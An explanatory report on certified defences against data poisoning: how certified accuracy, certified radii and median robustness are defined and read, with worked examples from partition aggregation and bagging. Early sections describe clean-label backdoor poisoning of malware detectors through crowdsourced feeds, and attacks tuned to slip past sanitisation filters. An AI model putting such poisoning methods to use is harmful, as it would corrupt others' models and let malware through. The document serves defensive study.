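# Certified accuracy against data poisoning and how to read it beside clean accuracy

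## Data poisoning, certificates and clean accuracy

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change its later predictions. Anyone who trains on data from outsiders, such as web pages, customer reviews or uploaded files, runs this risk. Since about 2020, computer scientists have built classifiers whose predictions come with proofs against poisoning. For a given input, the proof shows that no tampering up to a stated amount could have changed the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Researchers report it beside clean accuracy, the share that the same classifier labels correctly when its training data has not been poisoned. Some papers call clean accuracy "normal accuracy".

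### A malware detector and its training data

A malware detector is a classifier, a function that takes a description of an object and returns one label from a fixed list, here "benign" or "malware". The description is a list of values called features, which for a program might include its size or the libraries it loads. In EMBER 2018, a public dataset of Windows programs, each file has 2,381 features. Developers fit the classifier to a training set of labelled files, then measure its performance on a test set of labelled files that were not used in training.

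*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs and often get them from crowdsourced threat feeds. These feeds are the weak point because anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file. The feed's operator labels each submission by running a pool of antivirus engines over it.

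An attacker can exploit this without changing any labels. They take some harmless programs, write a signature into them (a fixed pattern of feature values that leaves the program working), and upload them. The antivirus engines correctly label the files benign. A company trains a classifier on them, and the classifier learns to associate the signature with harmless programs. The attacker then writes the same signature into malware and releases it.

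This works well in experiments. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, poisoned 1% of a training set drawn from EMBER 2018, overwriting 17 features in each chosen file. In their most effective setting, they poisoned benign files that resembled malware, and the poisoned model missed 98.87% of the malware carrying the signature, although an unpoisoned model caught it. When they picked benign files at random, the rate was 69.68%, and only 15.42% on a newer edition of the dataset. They altered lists of features rather than actual executables, though Severi's team had already built a tool that writes such signatures into working Windows programs.

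The same poisoned model was still right on 97.92% of test files without the signature, so a company that checked only ordinary accuracy would have had little reason to worry. Utomo and colleagues call this figure "clean accuracy", as is common in research on backdoors, where "clean" describes the test files and the model itself may be poisoned. In research on certificates, clean accuracy is the accuracy of a model trained on untouched data, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

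### Kinds of attack

In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training data and leaves the test input unmodified. For example, an attacker might poison a malware detector's training feed until one existing piece of malware passes as benign.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. The planted signature is the standard case, since it has no effect until it appears in a new file.

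A label-flipping attack changes the labels of training examples but not their features. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from its users, some of whom maliciously flag legitimate mail as spam and mark spam as innocuous. Flipping labels alone is always a trigger-less attack, because a test input has no label to flip. It is also poorly suited to the malware feed, where the antivirus engines assign the labels.

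A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and in how many examples. Rose and Oprea (2026) define it with four numbers in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*: how many training examples the attacker may corrupt, how far the features of each may move, how far each label may move, and how far the test input may move. Any claim of robustness holds only relative to a threat model, so a proof that covers ten flipped labels does not cover eleven, or ten programs with rewritten contents.

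### Why surviving known attacks is weak evidence

The natural way to evaluate a defence is to attack it. A successful attack proves the defence can fail, because it produces a poisoned dataset that breaks the model. But a failed attack shows only that one particular poisoned dataset did no harm, and the attacker is free to choose another.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five filters that discard suspicious-looking points before training. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, so by the usual standard the filters worked. They then designed three new attacks with the filters in mind. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. One simple trick was to place several poisoned points right next to each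 other, so that a filter that discards points far from their nearest neighbours would accept them.

The malware experiments show a similar reversal on a smaller scale. When Utomo and colleagues filled the signature with rare values, a standard anomaly detector found 100% of the poisoned files. When they kept the same features but used values that tend to occur together in benign programs, the detector found none. Testing it only against the first signature would have missed this failure. The second signature still got 86.86% of malware past a model trained on the poisoned files.

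Better testing would help. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences against backdoors and found that only about 58% of them considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs around it. Of the five attacks that researchers used most often for testing, the newest dated from 2021. But the reviewers add that an adaptive test does not on its own show that a defence is effective. Research on altered test inputs, a neighbouring field, supports this caution. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defences there repeatedly passed weak evaluations and then failed against stronger attacks, and one group circumvented 13 of them.

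Published poisoning attacks can be fragile too, and their success depends heavily on the experimental settings. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) acknowledges this but still argues for provable defences, because current attacks succeed in many scenarios and somebody may devise stronger ones. That seems right for security, since a defender has to choose a training method before knowing who will attack, and future attacks may be less fragile than today's.

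### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same for every training dataset an attacker could produce within a stated threat model. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker produces the dataset, so it also covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, as long as the resulting dataset stays within the threat model.

The set of possible poisoned datasets is far too large to check by trial. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni give an example in their paper on *BagFlip*, a certified defence against both trigger-less and backdoor attacks. If an attacker may change 10 of 1,000 training examples, there can already be more than 10^30 possible datasets. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick the 10 examples, and if each has just five alternative versions, the count grows by a factor of 5^10, or nearly ten million. Real programs have many more than five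 alternative versions. Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one graphics processor to train 1,000 small image classifiers, a little under a minute each. At that pace, 10^30 trainings would take more than 10^24 years.

So the proof has to rely on how the classifier works. Most methods train many models on different portions or noisy versions of the data, combine their predictions by vote, and bound how far a limited number of changed examples can shift the vote.

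The exact condition treats training and prediction as a single function. Let D be the training set and x a test input, and write A(D, x) for the label that x receives from the classifier trained on D. Let S(D, r) be the collection of all datasets that the threat model allows an attacker to make from D by changing at most r examples. The prediction on x is robust to trigger-less attacks at r if

A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r).

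For a backdoor attack the test input may change as well, and the condition becomes

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r) and every x′ that the attacker may make from x.

In the malware example, D is the feed without the attacker's changes, D′ is the feed with some programs altered, and x is a new file to be classified. The collection S(D, r) only grows as r grows, so a condition that holds for 20 changed programs also holds for 19. The certified radius is the largest r for which a method can prove the condition for that x. Each test input has its own radius, and these radii can differ widely within the same test set.

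Because A includes training, the equation makes sense only if A gives the same answer every time it receives the same D and x. Ordinary neural network training does not guarantee this, because the outcome depends on random starting weights and on the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, therefore sort the examples before training and fix the random seeds, so that the same set of examples always yields the same classifier. Rose and Oprea allow random training and define the prediction through its average behaviour.

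The construction starts from a clean dataset D, but Zhang and colleagues show that the guarantee also applies when the defender has only data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker can turn the clean set into the poisoned one by changing r examples, then changing those examples back restores the clean set. A certificate computed on the suspect data therefore shows that the prediction would have been the same without the attack, provided the attacker changed no more examples than the certified radius allows. The defender doesn't need to find out which examples were poisoned, but does have to assume a limit on how many there could be, because no certificate can determine that number.

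A certified radius is also a lower bound. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* with two terms from formal verification. A method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything true. They present the first method for standard gradient-based training that is both, but their exact results so far cover only small linear models, and each result applies to one fixed random seed. Methods for larger models generally give up completeness. If such a method reports a radius of 12 for some file, then 12 changed programs cannot alter the verdict. The method proves nothing beyond 12, so 13 might alter it, or it might take 200.

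### A stable label can be a wrong label

The condition depends on whether two predictions agree, not on the true label of x, so both predictions may be wrong. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways."

If a detector ignores its training data and labels every file benign, poisoning cannot change its output, so every one of its predictions has an unlimited certified radius. On the EMBER 2018 test set, which contains 100,000 benign files and 100,000 malicious ones, this detector would miss all the malware and be wrong half the time. A metric that counted only certificates would still rank it above every serious competitor. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting a prediction only if it is correct as well as certified.

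Stability is sometimes worth having by itself. Rosenfeld gives the examples of loan and parole decisions, where a person may want assurance that nobody rigged the training data to force a particular outcome, whatever one thinks of the outcome. An average over a whole test set cannot give an individual that assurance. Earlier work on "certified defences", including a 2017 paper by Steinhardt and colleagues, offered average guarantees by bounding overall accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training data come from similar distributions. Levine and Feizi caution that "certified" had a substantially different meaning in that work, so its guarantees should not go on the same chart as certified accuracy.

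The term "certified accuracy" came from research on altered test inputs, where *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) already described it as a standard metric. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the idea to training data by certifying models against flipped labels, and Levine and Feizi extended it to attackers who insert or remove whole training examples.

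## How certified accuracy is defined and what the curve shows

To measure certified accuracy, a researcher trains the classifier on untouched data and runs it on a labelled test set. For each test input, they record the certified radius and whether the predicted label is right.

### The formula

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, define certified accuracy at a poisoning amount r with a formula that, in slightly simpler notation, reads

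CA_r = (1/m) · Σ 1[l_i = y_i] · 1[r_i ≥ r].

The sum runs over all m test inputs. For input i, l_i is the predicted label, y_i the true label and r_i the certified radius. Each bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if it doesn't, so an input adds to the sum only when both statements hold.

Jia and colleagues apply the formula to bagging, a method that trains many models on random samples of the training set and predicts the label that most of them choose. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, they report a certified accuracy of 91.1% at r = 100. This means that at least 9,110 of the test images get the right label, whichever 100 training images the attacker modifies, deletes or inserts.

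In their evaluation of BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues express the poisoning amount as a percentage R of the training set. They divide each radius by n, the number of training examples, which gives

CA_R = (1/m) · Σ 1[l_i = y_i] · 1[r_i/n ≥ R%].

The printed formula omits the division by m, although the paper describes the result as a percentage. At R = 0.5%, a certificate has to cover 300 changed images on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images.

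Bagging abstains, or declines to predict, when the votes do not separate the top two labels with enough statistical confidence. An abstention never counts as correct, but the input stays in the denominator, so a classifier cannot raise its certified accuracy by abstaining on hard inputs.

The vocabulary varies between papers. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which presents another voting defence, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* both call the metric "certified fraction". Jia and colleagues call the certified radius the "certified poisoning size". *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses separate terms for the two properties that the formula combines. A prediction is "certified stable" if no allowed change to the training data can alter it, and "certified correct" if it is also right.

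### A toy example

Suppose a malware detector classifies ten test files under a trigger-less threat model. It labels eight correctly, with certified radii of 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 7 and 12. It gets the other two wrong, with certified radii of 2 and 9.

| Poisoning amount r | Correctly labelled files with a radius of at least r | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80% |
| 1 | 7 | 70% |
| 2 to 3 | 5 | 50% |
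| 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 to 7 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 to 12 | 1 | 10% |
| 13 or more | 0 | 0% |

The two misclassified files add nothing to certified accuracy in any row, even though one of them has a radius of 9, a larger radius than all but one of the correctly classified files.

At r = 0 the attacker changes nothing, so the curve starts at 80%, the detector's clean accuracy. Under a backdoor threat model it could start lower, because the attacker may alter the test file even without changing the training data.

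### Reading the curve

For a single classifier, the curve can never rise as r increases. An input with a radius of at least 5 also has a radius of at least 4, so every input that counts at r = 5 also counts at r = 4, and the denominator is the same at every r.

The certified accuracy curves of two classifiers can cross. Zhang and colleagues ran bagging on MNIST, training each model on a sample of 100 images in one version and 80 in the other. Clean accuracy was higher with the larger samples, at 94.54% against 93.58%. But at R = 0.53%, certified accuracy was higher with the smaller samples, at 68.11% against 61.46%. Which version is better depends on how much poisoning the defender expects.

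Each point on the curve, CA_r, is a lower bound on test accuracy under any attack that changes at most r training examples. Every input that counts towards CA_r was classified correctly before the attack, and its certificate proves that the attack cannot change the prediction, so it is still classified correctly afterwards.

In the toy example, an attacker who changes four training examples cannot flip the predictions on the four correct files with radii of 4, 4, 7 and 12. The predictions on the correct files with radii of 0, 1, 1 and 3 may flip. The wrong file with a radius of 2 might flip to the right label, but the one with a radius of 9 must stay wrong. The certificates therefore put accuracy after the attack between 40% and 90%. The curve plots only the lower bound, and a real attack may leave accuracy well above it, partly because the formula allows a separate attack on each test input.

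Some of these bounds hold with certainty and others only with high probability. Levine and Feizi count the votes of a fixed set of models, so their radii have no sampling error. Jia and colleagues can train only a sample of the possible models (1,000 in most of their experiments) and must estimate the full vote. They limit the chance of any wrong certificate in the test set to 0.1%, so with 10,000 test images the limit for each image is one in ten million. Their curve therefore holds with 99.9% confidence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* adds that this limit applies to a test set of fixed size, and that the total chance of an error grows as a deployed classifier handles more inputs.

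The curve's drop between r and r + 1 equals the share of test inputs with a correct label and a radius of exactly r. In the toy example, the curve falls by 20 percentage points between r = 4 and r = 5 because two of the ten files have a correct label and a radius of 4. A steep stretch means many inputs with correct labels have radii in that range, and a flat stretch means none do.

Bagging on MNIST gives a curve with both gentle and steep parts. With samples of 100 images per model, Zhang and colleagues report these values:

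| Poisoning amount R | Approximate number of training images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 94.54% |
| 0.13% | 80 | 90.83% |
| 0.27% | 160 | 85.45% |
| 0.40% | 240 | 77.61% |
| 0.53% | 320 | 61.46% |
| 0.83% | 500 | 0% |

Certified accuracy falls by less than 4 points as the attacker's budget grows from 0 to 80 images, so few digits have very small radii. It falls by about 16 points from 240 to 320 images and reaches zero just after R = 0.66%, or about 400 images. Roughly three in five test images therefore have radii between 320 and 400. The radii cluster there because the method cannot prove larger ones, so the clustering does not show that the digits are about equally hard to attack.

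Levine and Feizi trained a classifier to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 13,007 training images, and considered an attacker who flips labels. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and the certified accuracy curve stayed flat at that level up to 5,952 flipped labels, nearly 46% of the training set. Every image that the classifier labelled correctly therefore had a radius of at least 5,952. A flat curve is a good result only if it is also high. The toy curve is flat from r = 8 to r = 12 because only one file is still certified at those radii.

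A curve also has one horizontal axis, while a threat model can set several limits. Rose and Oprea observe that certified defences typically report a radius along one of these limits and presumably hold the others fixed. They instead compute a robustness region, the set of all combinations of limits under which the prediction stays the same. An ordinary curve shows one slice through such regions, so the fixed limits need to appear next to it.

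### Median certified robustness

Papers often reduce the curve to one number. One option is the average radius, counting wrong predictions as zero. This average equals the sum of the curve's heights from r = 1 onwards, which is 3.2 in the toy example. However, a few very stable inputs can dominate it. In the toy example, the file with a radius of 12 contributes more than a third of the total. A median is less sensitive to such inputs.

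Levine and Feizi define median certified robustness as the largest amount of poisoning at which at least 50% of the test set has a correct and certified label. On a chart, this is the last point where the curve is at or above 50%. In the toy example that is r = 3, where five of the ten files have correct and certified labels.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use the same name but require certification for only half of the correctly classified inputs. The toy detector classifies eight files correctly, and four of those have a radius of at least 4, so the median becomes 4. In general, their line is at half the clean accuracy (40% here), so their median is never smaller than Levine and Feizi's.

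The difference between the two definitions grows as clean accuracy falls. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,200 base classifiers (the individual models that vote) has a clean accuracy of 95.85% and a median of 448 inserted or deleted images. Half of the correctly classified images is 47.9% of the test set, which is close to the 50% line. On CIFAR-10, their ensemble of 1,000 base classifiers has a clean accuracy of 44.52%. Its curve starts below the 50% line, so they report the median as "N/A". With Mohgaonkar and colleagues' definition, the line would be at about 22%, and the ensemble would have a median.

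That makes their version usable for weak classifiers, but also easier to misread. A detector that labels only two of the ten files correctly, each with a radius of 12, would have a median of 12 among correctly classified files. That is three times the median of the detector in the table, although it gets eight files wrong. Under Levine and Feizi's version, it would have no median.

The same caution applies when comparing real ensembles. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a median of 219 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 for an ensemble of 10 base classifiers, against 173 for one of 1,000. Each median covers only the images that ensemble labels correctly, so the comparison leaves out any difference in clean accuracy.

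Even with an agreed denominator, the median determines only one point on the curve. Suppose two classifiers each label all ten files correctly. The first has a radius of 3 on every file, while the second has a radius of 3 on five files and 0 on the rest. Both have a median of 3, but at r = 3 the first has a certified accuracy of 100% and the second has 50%.

### Other guarantees with similar names

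Research on altered test inputs uses the same formula, but there the radius is the distance by which an attacker may move the features of a test input, and it does not measure poisoning of the training data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a certified accuracy that, in one setting, stays at 60% or more up to a radius of 0.30 and drops sharply near 0.46.

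Certified accuracy is more easily confused with guarantees about averages, such as those in the early work on "certified defences". To mark the difference, researchers call a defence "pointwise" if it gives a certificate for each test point, a term Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced.

One bound on an average comes from differential privacy, a property of randomised training that limits how much any one example can influence the result. In its basic form, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of possible models by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. After k changes the factor is at most e^(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this to limit what a poisoner can achieve on average. They consider any non-negative quantity that the attacker wants to make small, and prove that k changes cannot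 push its expected value below e^(−kε) times the clean value. If the quantity is test accuracy, then

expected accuracy after k changes ≥ e^(−kε) × expected clean accuracy.

With ε = 0.3 and an expected clean accuracy of 95%, changing ten examples reduces the bound to about 4.7%. Jia and colleagues plotted a bound of this type on the same chart as their own results and called both "certified accuracy". They used the digits 1 and 7, the same ε and a slightly weaker form of privacy. With 50 poisoned examples, the privacy bound was zero, while bagging still had a certified accuracy of 96.95%. The privacy bound may be too pessimistic, since Ma and colleagues found that their attacks did less damage than the theory allows.

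The two curves on that chart also mean different things. "Expected" in the privacy bound means averaged over the random noise in training. An expected accuracy of 50% could mean that half of the test inputs are classified correctly in every training run, or that every input is classified correctly in half of the runs. In the second case, the defender can't rely on the model for any input.

The limitation comes from the quantity that Ma and colleagues chose to bound. Differential privacy can also support pointwise certificates. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) considers, for one test input at a time, how often the randomised procedure gives each label. Differential privacy limits how far an attacker can shift those frequencies. If the most frequent label stays ahead of the runner-up under every shift within that limit,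 the prediction is certified, and the resulting certified accuracy is pointwise.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the average test loss, a score that penalises wrong and unsure predictions. Their defender discards outliers and trains on the remaining data. They first approximate the test loss by the loss on clean training data, which is reasonable if the training set is large enough. Because loss is never negative, adding the poisoned points cannot lower the total, so the loss on the combined data is an upper bound. They then search for the poisoned points that make this bound as large as possible. The result is approximate because it relies on that first step and assumes that discarding outliers does not remove clean examples that matter.

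An idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class has a certified error of at most 7% on the digits 1 and 7, even when the attacker adds poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. This bound does not amount to a certified accuracy of 93% at R = 30%, because it does not identify which inputs may be misclassified. The idealised filter is also impossible to build. When the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%.

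Bounds on averages are useful when an attacker wants to ruin a classifier's overall performance, which is the case Steinhardt and colleagues considered. They also work when predictions are numbers rather than labels that are either right or wrong. Sosnin and colleagues, for example, report certified accuracy for their image classifiers, but they bound the mean squared error of a network that predicts household electricity use.

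## Where the certified radius comes from

The formula for certified accuracy takes each test input's radius as given. Most methods derive that radius from a vote among models. If each training example can influence only a few of these models, altering a few examples can change only a few votes.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi built the simplest version, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It divides the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k, and take the remainder. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values sum to 20,417 goes into part 17.

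The defender then trains one base classifier on each part. To label a new input, they run all k base classifiers and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, they return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or deleting an example changes the contents of only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the defender instead assigned examples in order, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on, deleting the first example would shift every later one into a different part and could change all k models.

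The same condition lets the method work on data whose items depend on each other. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to graphs, where nodes link to one another. The guarantee holds as long as the value of one item never affects which part another item goes into.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c, and n_c′ the number for some other label c′. Levine and Feizi prove that the prediction cannot change as long as the attacker inserts or deletes at most

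r = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

training examples. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term 1[c′ < c] gives one extra vote to any label that would win a tie against c. The division by two reflects the worst case, in which a changed model switches from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap shrinks by two.

Suppose an ensemble of k = 50 models classifies a handwritten digit. Thirty models vote for 7, twelve vote for 1, and the other eight split among the remaining digits. Ties go to the smaller digit, so the twelve votes for 1 count as thirteen. The radius is ⌊(30 − 13)/2⌋ = 8. Eight insertions or deletions could at worst make the vote 22 to 20, and 7 would still win. A ninth could make it 21 to 21, and the tie would go to 1. If 7 won ties instead, the radius would be 9.

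This calculation uses only the vote count. It allows for an attacker who knows the hash, puts each poisoned example in a different part of the training data, and changes a model's vote with each one. An attacker who put all nine examples in the same part would change only one vote.

If the attacker can change labels but not features, the defender can do better. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, SS-DPA, trains every base classifier on all the training images without their labels, then gives it only the labels from its own part. The defender can safely sort the images and assign them to parts in order, because flipping a label does not change an image's place in the order.

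The extra data raises the base classifiers' average accuracy from 56.39% to 89.06% on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. More of them agree on the right label, and the vote gaps widen. The median certified robustness is 25 flipped labels, compared with 9 insertions or deletions for the general method with the same number of parts.

Later work gets larger radii from similar ensembles. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits the data into k × d smaller parts and uses each part in d of k × d models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data. A changed example now affects d models, but the proof uses those models' original votes, and a model that already voted for the runner-up can't add to the runner-up's total. This raises certified accuracy by up to 3.87 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but requires training d times as many models.

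*Run-Off Election* changes the vote instead. After a first round, all the models choose between the top two labels. In the digit example, the eight models that voted for neither 7 nor 1 would have to choose between those two, and any that chose 7 would widen its lead. The proof must also cover the first round, since an attacker might push a different label into the second.

Voting certificates cover choices from a fixed list of labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives the first poisoning guarantees for generated text, including tool calls made by AI agents.

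### Bagging

Jia and colleagues replace the fixed parts with random subsamples. Each base classifier trains on k examples drawn at random from the training set, with replacement, so an example can appear more than once. Here k is the size of a subsample, whereas in DPA it is the number of parts.

For a given test input, let p_j be the probability that a base classifier trained on a random subsample predicts label j. The ensemble predicts the label with the highest probability. The certified radius depends on the gap between that probability and the second highest.

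If an attacker modifies r of the n training examples, one random draw misses all the modified examples with probability 1 − r/n, so a subsample of k draws misses them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. Such subsamples are as likely as they were without the attack, and the models trained on them vote as before. The attacker can influence only the votes from the remaining share of subsamples, 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

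In the worst case, every model in that share voted for the top label before the attack and votes for the runner-up afterwards. The gap then shrinks by twice the share, for the same reason that DPA divides by two. The prediction stays the same if

gap > 2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)^k).

The largest whole number r that satisfies this condition is the certified radius for modified examples:

r* = ⌈n · (1 − (1 − gap/2)^(1/k)) − 1⌉,

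where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Jia and colleagues' full formula also has two rounding terms, which are negligible at realistic sizes, and they derive separate formulas for attackers who only insert or only delete.

For MNIST, n is 60,000. Take k = 100 and suppose that 88% of subsamples lead to the label 7 and 8% to the label 1, a gap of 80 percentage points. The formula gives r* = 305. With 305 modified images, about 39.9% of subsamples contain at least one of them, and twice that is 79.9%, just under the gap. With 306 images, twice the share is 80.1%, which exceeds the gap, so the proof fails.

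Anything that makes the base classifiers agree more often raises the radius. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues improved certified accuracy considerably by using image features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their certificate assumes that nobody poisoned the ImageNet network.

A defence can also add random noise to the whole training set instead of drawing a subsample. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this approach against flipped labels. Their classifiers are linear, so they can calculate the outcome of the vote without training many models. BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, combines noise with subsampling.

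### Estimating the vote from a sample of models

MNIST has about 10^478 ordered subsamples of 100 images, so nobody can compute the probabilities p_j exactly. Jia and colleagues instead estimate them from the votes of N base classifiers, usually 1,000. If 880 of 1,000 classifiers vote for 7, p_7 is probably near 88%, but it could be lower, and a radius based on 88% would then be too large.

The certified radius is calculated from a lower bound on the top label's share of the votes and an upper bound on the runner-up's. Both come from the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a count. The lower bound is the true share at which the probability of getting 880 or more of the N votes equals a chosen small value. The method uses the exact distribution of the count, so N does not have to be large.

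The next step is to choose that small probability so that the chance of any wrong radius in the test set stays within Jia and colleagues' limit of 0.1%. The same 1,000 models vote on every test image, so an unlucky set of subsamples could cause errors on many images at once. The Bonferroni correction still works in this case because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the errors are related. Dividing the 0.1% equally among the test images gives the limit of one in ten million per image. Each image needs a bound for each of ten labels, which leaves a chance of error of one in 100 million per bound.

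Such strict limits reduce the radius considerably. With 880 votes for 7 and 80 for 1, the bounds are about 81.4% and 13.8%. The gap in the formula falls from 0.8 to about 0.68, and the radius falls from 305 to about 247. Training more models narrows the bounds, and Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy rises with N and depends fairly little on the confidence level.

The method abstains unless the top label's lower bound is above the runner-up's upper bound. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 models vote for 7 and 350 for 1. The lower bound for 7 is about 36% and the upper bound for 1 is about 44%, so we can't tell which label leads. Separating the bounds would take roughly 3,000 models with the same vote shares.

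DPA's k models are the entire ensemble, so there is no larger vote to estimate. With 1,000 parts and the same count of 450 votes for 7 and 350 for 1, DPA would predict 7 with a radius of 49, even if 1 wins ties. Its certificate holds with certainty, provided that training is deterministic. Bagging doesn't need that condition because its proof also covers random training.

The 99.9% confidence in a bagging certificate is the confidence that the vote bounds, which are estimated from a sample of trained models, are correct, not the chance of surviving an attack. If the bounds are correct, no attack within the radius can change the full ensemble's prediction, but the stated radius may be too large if they are wrong.

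Deterministic voting also seems to give larger certificates in practice. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports that DPA certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. The randomised methods certify less than 40% and 25%, respectively. The comparison is fair for attackers who only insert examples, but the randomised methods cover a somewhat broader threat model.

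*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes "hash bagging", which chooses the subsamples with a hash function instead of at random. Random subsampling puts some training examples into more models than others, and those examples give an attacker more influence. The hash function controls how many models each example can end up in.

### Why a curve can drop suddenly to zero

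The certified radius is largest when the vote is unanimous, so every voting method has a maximum radius. This maximum depends on the method's settings and is the same for easy and difficult inputs.

DPA's certified radius cannot exceed k/2, because even if all k models agree, an attacker who changes half of their votes can force a tie. With 1,200 parts, no MNIST image can have a radius above 600 insertions or deletions, or 1% of the training set.

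Some ensembles reach or nearly reach this limit on at least half of their test set. Levine and Feizi tested the label-flipping version on photographs of German traffic signs. With 50, 100 and 200 parts, the median certified robustness was 25, 50 and 99 flipped labels, at or just below k/2. The votes on at least half of the test images must therefore have been nearly unanimous, and the number of models limited their radii. With 400 parts, the median was 176, further below the limit of 200.

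For bagging, setting the gap to 1 in the formula gives the ceiling on the certified radius. It is just below the point where half of all subsamples contain a modified example. With 1,000 trained models, the ceiling is slightly lower because, even if they all agree, the lower bound on the top label's share of the full vote is about 98.2%. The table applies the formula to settings that Jia and colleagues used, with poisoning measured as the number of modified examples.

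| Dataset | Subsample size k | Ceiling if the full vote is unanimous | Ceiling if 1,000 trained models are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 1,370 (2.28%) | about 1,300 (2.17%) |
| MNIST | 100 | 414 (0.69%) | about 393 (0.66%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 69 (0.14%) | about 65 (0.13%) |

The bagging curve that Zhang and colleagues report for MNIST with subsamples of 100 images drops steeply to zero just after R = 0.66% because the ceiling for 1,000 models is at almost exactly that point. Beyond it, the method cannot certify any image, however confidently the ensemble classifies it. The zero is not evidence that an attacker who modifies 400 images could make the classifier fail on even one digit.

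Computing the ceiling from the settings helps show whether a sudden drop reflects a weakness of the classifier. If the drop is at the ceiling, a different method or different settings might certify much more. If the curve falls well before the ceiling, the vote gaps are small, and the models disagree about many inputs even without poisoning.

Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius is "tight", meaning that for any larger poisoning amount, there is some base learning algorithm with the same vote bounds, and some poisoned dataset, that would change the prediction or produce a tie. That algorithm need not resemble the one in use. It could be a contrived learner that switches its vote whenever its subsample contains even one modified example. A neural network trained on 99 good digits and one bad one may well give the same answer, but Jia and colleagues can't assume this because their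 proof covers every possible learning algorithm.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues show how much this pessimism can reduce the certified radius. Their method, EnsembleCert, takes the number of labels an attacker would have to flip in each base classifier's part of the training data to change that classifier's vote. It then finds the set of votes that would change the outcome with the fewest total flips. DPA in effect assumes that one flip is enough to change any vote.

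Suppose three models all vote for the same label, and changing any one model's vote takes 20 flipped training labels. The attacker has to change two votes, which takes 40 flips, so the radius is 39, whereas DPA's formula gives 1.

The difference is large on real data too. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' ensemble of 10 base classifiers on CIFAR-10 has a median radius of 219 flipped labels among the images it classifies correctly, while DPA's formula could never certify more than 5. Their main results cover only label flips and rely on exact certificates for idealised, very wide neural networks. They are still good evidence that the k/2 ceiling comes from ignoring how the models work, and that the ensemble may be far more robust.

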